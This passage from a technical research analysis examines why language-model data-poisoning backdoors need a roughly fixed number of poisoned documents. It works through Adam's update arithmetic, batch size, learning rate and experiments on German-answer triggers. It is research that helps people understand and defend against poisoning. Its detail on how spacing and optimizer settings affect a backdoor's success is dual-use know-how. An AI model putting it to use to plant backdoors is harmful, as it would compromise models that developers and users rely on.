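The learning rate changes the size of each step, so it should also change the number of poisoned examples needed. In the GPT-3.5 experiment with German answers, a sixteenfold change in the learning rate raised that number by much less, from 20 to 90. The researchers tested numbers in steps of ten, so the true increase was between fourfold and ninefold. In the Llama runs, a learning rate that fell steadily toward zero made no difference to poison spread evenly through the data, but it made poison placed at the end much less effective because the steps there were tiny.

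### What Adam does with a gradient

Researchers call the plain update used so far stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most language models train with Adam or a close variant. For each parameter separately, Adam does three things at every update:

1. It updates a running average of the gradient: m = 0.9·m + 0.1·g.
2. It updates a running average of the squared gradient: v = 0.999·v + 0.001·g².
3. It subtracts η · m/√v from the parameter.

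The constants 0.9 and 0.999 are common values for the settings β1 and β2. With these values, m averages over about the last 10 updates and v over about the last 1,000. Because both averages start at zero, Adam corrects them early in training. *Adam* (2014), the original paper, points out that the scale of the gradients cancels. If every gradient were ten times as large, m and √v would both be ten times as large and the step would be the same.

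Suppose a parameter's gradient is zero on every clean document. When a poisoned document arrives after a long gap, m is 0.1·g and √v is √(0.001·g²), or about 0.032·g. The parameter therefore moves by 0.1/0.032, or about 3.2 learning rates. This step doesn't depend on the size of g, so the poisoned document's small weight in its batch doesn't reduce it. The original Adam paper gives the same expression, (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), as the largest step for a gradient that has been zero at every earlier update.

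The parameter also keeps moving afterward. The next gradients are zero, but m shrinks by only 10% per update, so the following steps are 2.8 learning rates, then 2.6, and continue to shrink. The steps total about 32 learning rates. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the same effect, in which the optimizer continues to apply updates between nonzero gradients. The calculation holds only if v has a longer memory than m, as it does in every major training pipeline listed in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026).

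If a poisoned document arrives every G updates, v still contains some of the earlier ones when the next arrives. Adding up what remains gives

v = 0.001·g² / (1 − 0.999^G)

movement per poisoned document = η · √((1 − 0.999^G) / 0.001)

For gaps of up to a few hundred updates this is close to η·√G.

| Updates between poisoned documents | Movement per document, in learning rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
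| 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 32 |

Rarer poison therefore produces larger steps, up to a limit set by how much a single document can contribute. Below that limit, each poisoned document reduces the progress made on later ones, because the square of its large gradient stays in Adam's denominator for many updates. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) analyzes this effect for rare large gradients in general.

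Over a run of T updates with k poisoned documents, the total movement is about η·√(k·T) when the gaps between poisoned documents are short and 32·η·k when they are long. The number of poisoned documents needed is constant in the long-gap case, because the total does not depend on T. In the short-gap case, more clean data would help the attacker, because the total grows with T.

### Checking the rule against full pretraining

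The full pretraining runs allow a rough check. If they used Pythia's batch size of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the smallest model would take about 5,700 updates and the largest about 124,000. The table gives the total movement, in multiples of the learning rate, of a parameter that receives gradients only from poisoned documents. It uses two values of β2 because some language models are trained with 0.95, which shortens the averaging window of v to about 20 updates.

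| Model and poisoned documents | Updates between them | Movement, β2 = 0.999 | Movement, β2 = 0.95 | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 100 | 57 | 750 | 560 | Failed |
| 600 million parameters, 250 | 23 | 1,200 | 1,100 | Worked |
| 13 billion parameters, 100 | 1,240 | 2,700 | 580 | Failed |
| 13 billion parameters, 250 | 496 | 4,900 | 1,500 | Worked |

With the long memory, no single threshold fits the results, because the 100 documents that were not enough in the largest model moved the parameter more than twice as far as the 250 that were enough in the smallest. With the short memory, any threshold between 580 and 1,100 fits all four results. The comparison assumes that both models used the same learning rate and needed the parameter to move equally far, which may not be true. It shows that Adam on its own can make the number of poisoned documents needed nearly constant,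 but only when the gaps between them are long compared with the memory of v.

### Rare tokens under Adam and SGD

Research on rare words supports the idea that Adam cancels the effect of low frequency. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the tokens by frequency. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

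As a simplified case, suppose a parameter's loss counts for only 0.1% of the total. At a learning rate of 1, plain gradient descent closes 0.1% of the remaining distance per update, so 37% is still left after 1,000 updates. Sign descent resembles Adam but moves each parameter by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient, so the 0.1% weight doesn't affect its steps.

Kunstner and colleagues also built an image test that closely resembles a backdoor. They copied images from a set of handwritten digits and put a barcode in a corner of each copy, adding about 10,000 new classes of five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on these classes, but Adam learned them. Training was full-batch, meaning every update averaged over the whole dataset, so each example's weight in the batch equaled its share of the data. However, they measured only how well the models fit the training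 images, and the rare classes together made up half the dataset, a far larger share than 250 documents among billions of tokens.

They note an exception when the examples are nearly orthogonal to one another, in which case gradient descent learns rare classes as fast as common ones. This matters for backdoors because premise 3 requires clean and backdoor gradients to be approximately orthogonal. The closer a real network comes to meeting that requirement, the less the attacker needs Adam.

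### Parameters that clean text also moves

Very few of a language model's parameters are trained only by poisoned documents. The clearest candidate is the input embedding (the list of numbers the model looks up when it reads a token) of a token that appears in no clean document. But most triggers consist of several ordinary tokens, and clean text trains their embeddings too. It also trains the layers between input and output, since they process every document.

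The output layer is also shared, because at every position the model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. The gradient on a token's score is p − y, where p is that probability and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. A rare token gets a slight downward push at nearly every position and a strong upward push at the few positions where it is correct. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) finds that the strong pushes usually dominate while the model still gives the token little probability, so early in training these parameters come close to the ideal case.

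For a parameter that clean text also moves, let s be the typical size of its clean gradient and h the size of the gradient that poison adds to a batch. The movement per poisoned batch becomes roughly

η · h / √(s² + h²/K)

where K is the expression (1 − 0.999^G)/0.001 from before. If h is much larger than s, this is the earlier result, and h cancels. If h is much smaller, it reduces to η·h/s, which is proportional to the poison's weight in the batch. For a single poisoned document among a thousand clean ones, the second case must be the usual one. Adam then behaves like the plain update with a rescaled learning rate. The number of poisoned documents still determines the total, as in the one-pass calculation, but for the reason given there and not because of anything special about Adam.

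The formula also offers an explanation for the results of the density experiment. If h equals s when 10% of every batch is poisoned, the parameter moves 0.71 learning rates per update. At 50% poison, h is five times as large, but the parameter moves only 0.98 learning rates. Since five times as many poisoned sequences per batch move the parameter only 1.4 times as far, learning the backdoor takes about 3.6 times as many poisoned sequences and somewhat fewer updates, as Souly and colleagues found. Spacing the poisoned batches five updates apart raises the movement per batch by only 29% in this case, compared with 124% for a parameter that only poison affects. They saw little effect of spacing, and one this small would be easy to miss.

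### Adam makes weak opposition stronger

Adam can also work against the attacker. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, studied how rare, strong pushes raise a rare token's score while frequent, weak ones lower it. Under SGD, but not under Adam, these pushes balance when the model's probability for the token equals its true frequency. Each strong push increases v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and this shrinks the push itself. v then decays until the token next appears, so Adam divides the weak opposing pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

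Kar solved for the balance point of a token that appears at regular intervals under RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average m. The balance point depends on the gap between appearances divided by the memory of v. If the two are equal, the token ends up with 77% of its true frequency. If the gap is five times the memory, it gets 22%, and at ten times, 3%. The bias is larger when appearances are random. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because the upward and downward steps shrink together.

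Kar trained a tiny language model on synthetic data with Adam. The model gave the rarest tokens about 7% of their true frequency when β2 was 0.95 and 94% when β2 was 0.999. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models.

If clean documents push against a backdoor even slightly, training with Adam would weaken it faster than the poison's share of the data falls. With a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus widens the gaps between them, and Adam then gives each weak opposing gradient more force. This effect disappears only if clean documents provide no consistent gradient against the backdoor. An explanation based on Adam therefore depends more on the absence of an opposing gradient than one based on SGD does.

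### Why twenty examples worked at the start and not at the end

In the Llama fine-tuning runs, 20 poisoned examples were enough when placed at the start but not at the end, though 100 or more worked very well even at the end. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

If those runs used Adam, as most fine-tuning does, part of the answer may be the delay built into m, Adam's running average of gradients. With their matching refusals, 20 poisoned examples fill two batches of 32 at most. Each update applies only 10% of a new gradient and leaves the rest for later updates. At the end of training there are no later updates, so the last batch contributes 10% of its gradient and the one before it 19%, or about a seventh of the two combined. With 100 poisoned examples, the poison covers the last six or so updates and contributes about six times as much in total. At the start of training,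 by contrast, Adam's correction for averages that start at zero makes the first step a full learning rate in nearly every parameter, and the first gradient keeps contributing to the following updates.

This explanation fits another of their findings, that poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. But it can't explain why the attack that put the poison at the end of fine-tuning needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless ones than after 1,000. The delay is the same in both cases, so the harmless data must have changed something else.

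### Replacing Adam with SGD

Clarke and colleagues tested the optimizer's role directly by training Gemma-3-4b-it with different optimizers on 15,000 poisoned number lists and 15,000 clean ones. With AdamW, which is Adam with a separate form of weight decay, the model answered Michael in German 88% to 98% of the time. With plain SGD, it never did so in any of nine runs at three learning rates.

In the bird-name experiment, SGD transmitted a little of the behavior but did not tie it to the trigger. The rate of 19th-century answers was 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% for other prompts. With AdamW, it was between 16% and 80.5% for Michael and at most 5% for other prompts. This suggests Adam helps most with tying a behavior to a weak feature such as a name. Clarke and colleagues caution that the SGD runs may have trained too little, even where the training loss matched.

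Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* when they used lists of numbers to pass on preferences, such as a liking for cats. SGD reached about as low a training loss as Adam but did not transmit the preference. They traced this to a small fraction of parameters with very large gradients, which dominate the SGD updates and obscure a weak but consistent signal.

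In a follow-up experiment, Blank and colleagues ran Adam for one pass, froze the scaling it had given each parameter, and used those fixed scales in a new SGD run. The preference transferred. Fixed scales can't give a gradient a larger step for being rare, so in this case Adam's benefit came from evening out the parameters and not from the mechanism in the derivation. Blank and colleagues also mention that another team got SGD to work by tuning its settings, but Blank's team could not reproduce the result. Both studies trained only LoRA's added parameters, and neither varied the amount of clean data under SGD.

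Results from image classifiers are mixed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested two attacks that earlier researchers had tried only on models pretrained with Adam, and found that models trained with SGD were significantly harder to poison. *BackWeak* (2025) set learning rates to give both optimizers comparably small steps and found that the choice of optimizer had only a minor influence, though Adam generally did better on the harder of two datasets.

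The 2021 image-text experiment is the strongest evidence that the optimizer isn't essential. Carlini and Terzis report training with momentum SGD, which averages recent gradients but does not divide by their size, and the backdoor's strength still depended on the number of poisoned images once there were enough. However, they also state that they kept all of CLIP's training settings, and OpenAI trained CLIP with Adam, so they may have named the wrong optimizer. If they did use momentum SGD, the number of poisoned images needed can stay roughly constant without an adaptive optimizer.

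### Fewer than one poisoned example per batch

Clarke and colleagues found a limit that seems to depend on batch size. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones for ten passes, three times at each batch size.

| Batch size | Updates in the run | Poisoned lists per batch, on average | Highest German rate in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 63,000 | 0.08 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
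| 32 | about 31,000 | 0.16 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | about 16,000 | 0.32 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | about 7,900 | 0.64 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | about 3,900 | 1.27 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

The number of poisoned updates does not explain the outcome. The smallest batches failed even though they gave the model about 4,800 updates containing poison, against about 2,800 at a batch size of 256, and each poisoned list had 16 times the weight in its batch. Noise may be the reason. With the same learning rate, Adam's steps are about as long for a small batch as for a large one, so 16 times as many noisy steps can move the model far from a weakly learned association.

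Adding clean lists at a batch size of 128 had a similar effect. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, and at 0% and 2% with 200,000. There was no such decline with 1,500 poisoned lists. Every run peaked between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean lists, when a batch held 0.48 poisoned lists on average. The digit classifier showed a weak version of the same pattern. With 50 poisoned digits, its backdoor rate fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the clean digits increased from 5,000 to 9,000 and the average number of poisoned digits per batch dropped below 0.5.

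An attack therefore needs at least one poisoned example per batch only when it is near its threshold, where clean data also dilutes other backdoors. The backdoor worked in the full pretraining runs, where the 250 documents would have been 23 to 500 updates apart if the batches were the size of Pythia's.

Another comparison supports the idea that the number of exposures matters more than the number of distinct examples. One pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists gave a German rate of 84%. Ten passes over a tenth of that data gave 72% and 77% in two sets of runs. Both schedules took about 8,200 updates and included 50,000 exposures to poisoned lists.

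### Larger batches and high-loss poison

Developers usually train larger models with larger batches, so averaging gradients over the batch could dilute the poison even if clean text does not counteract it. The amount of dilution depends on which of the cases above applies. If the batch grows sixteenfold and the learning rate stays the same, each poisoned document's contribution to an update falls to a sixteenth under SGD, but Adam leaves it unchanged for a parameter that only poisoned documents affect.

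The shared parameters fall in between. Their h shrinks sixteenfold, but if the clean gradient is mostly random variation between documents, averaging also shrinks s by a factor of four, the square root of 16. The ratio h/s, and with it the push, then falls to a quarter. If developers raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule of thumb for Adam, the push stays the same. Larger batches therefore weaken the poison less under Adam than under SGD, though Adam does not remove the effect entirely. Nobody has tested this with a backdoor by enlarging the batch and the corpus together while keeping the model fixed.

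Random tokens have about four times the loss of ordinary prose, but a poisoned document in the gibberish backdoor doesn't necessarily make an unusually large update. The gradient on the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so its size can never exceed 1. A token with a loss of 3 has a probability of 5% and a gradient of −0.95. At a loss of 12.2, the gradient is −0.99999, only 5% stronger.

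The gibberish attack differs in how many tokens push the model in the same direction. Each poisoned document held between 400 and 900 random tokens, all of which teach the model to stop expecting sensible text. In ordinary documents, the model already predicts many tokens well, so they produce almost no gradient, and the gradients from the rest point in many directions. A poisoned document can therefore have more influence than its share of the batch in the direction the backdoor needs. A short number list lacks this advantage, which may be why that attack worked poorly at one poisoned example per batch while the gibberish attack still worked at one in several hundred batches.

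### Whether the optimizer account stands on its own

When poison is so rare that each batch contains at most one poisoned document, the number of poisoned updates equals the number of poisoned documents. Saying that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned updates therefore only restates the finding that it needs a certain number of poisoned documents. A full explanation must also cover why the clean updates in between don't undo the poisoned ones, and step size and step count don't explain that.

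In the GPT-3.5 runs with opposing data, 100 German questions with English answers sharply weakened a backdoor that up to 100,000 English questions had not weakened. The poisoned updates had already happened, and the 100 corrective examples added far fewer steps than the English questions did, so only the content of the clean data can explain the difference. A model that trained on the poisoned lists alone for 8,210 updates learned no German, so a long run of poisoned updates isn't always sufficient either.

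The optimizer account is more useful as support for premise 4, that each poisoned document strengthens the behavior by an amount that doesn't shrink as the corpus grows. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the one-pass calculation gives the same result for SGD. Adam extends this result, at least partly, to training runs in which the batch grows too. It also helps explain why density, learning rate and position change the required number of poisoned documents by several times. The optimizer account is a weaker explanation of why that number stays the same when only the amount of clean data changes.

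Training the same model on two corpora of different sizes, once with Adam and once with well-tuned SGD, would show how much the optimizer contributes. If the required number of poisoned documents did not change with corpus size under either optimizer, Adam would affect only how large that number is. If it stayed constant under Adam but rose with corpus size under SGD, premise 4 would depend on the optimizer, and the absence of contrary gradients would not fully explain the result.
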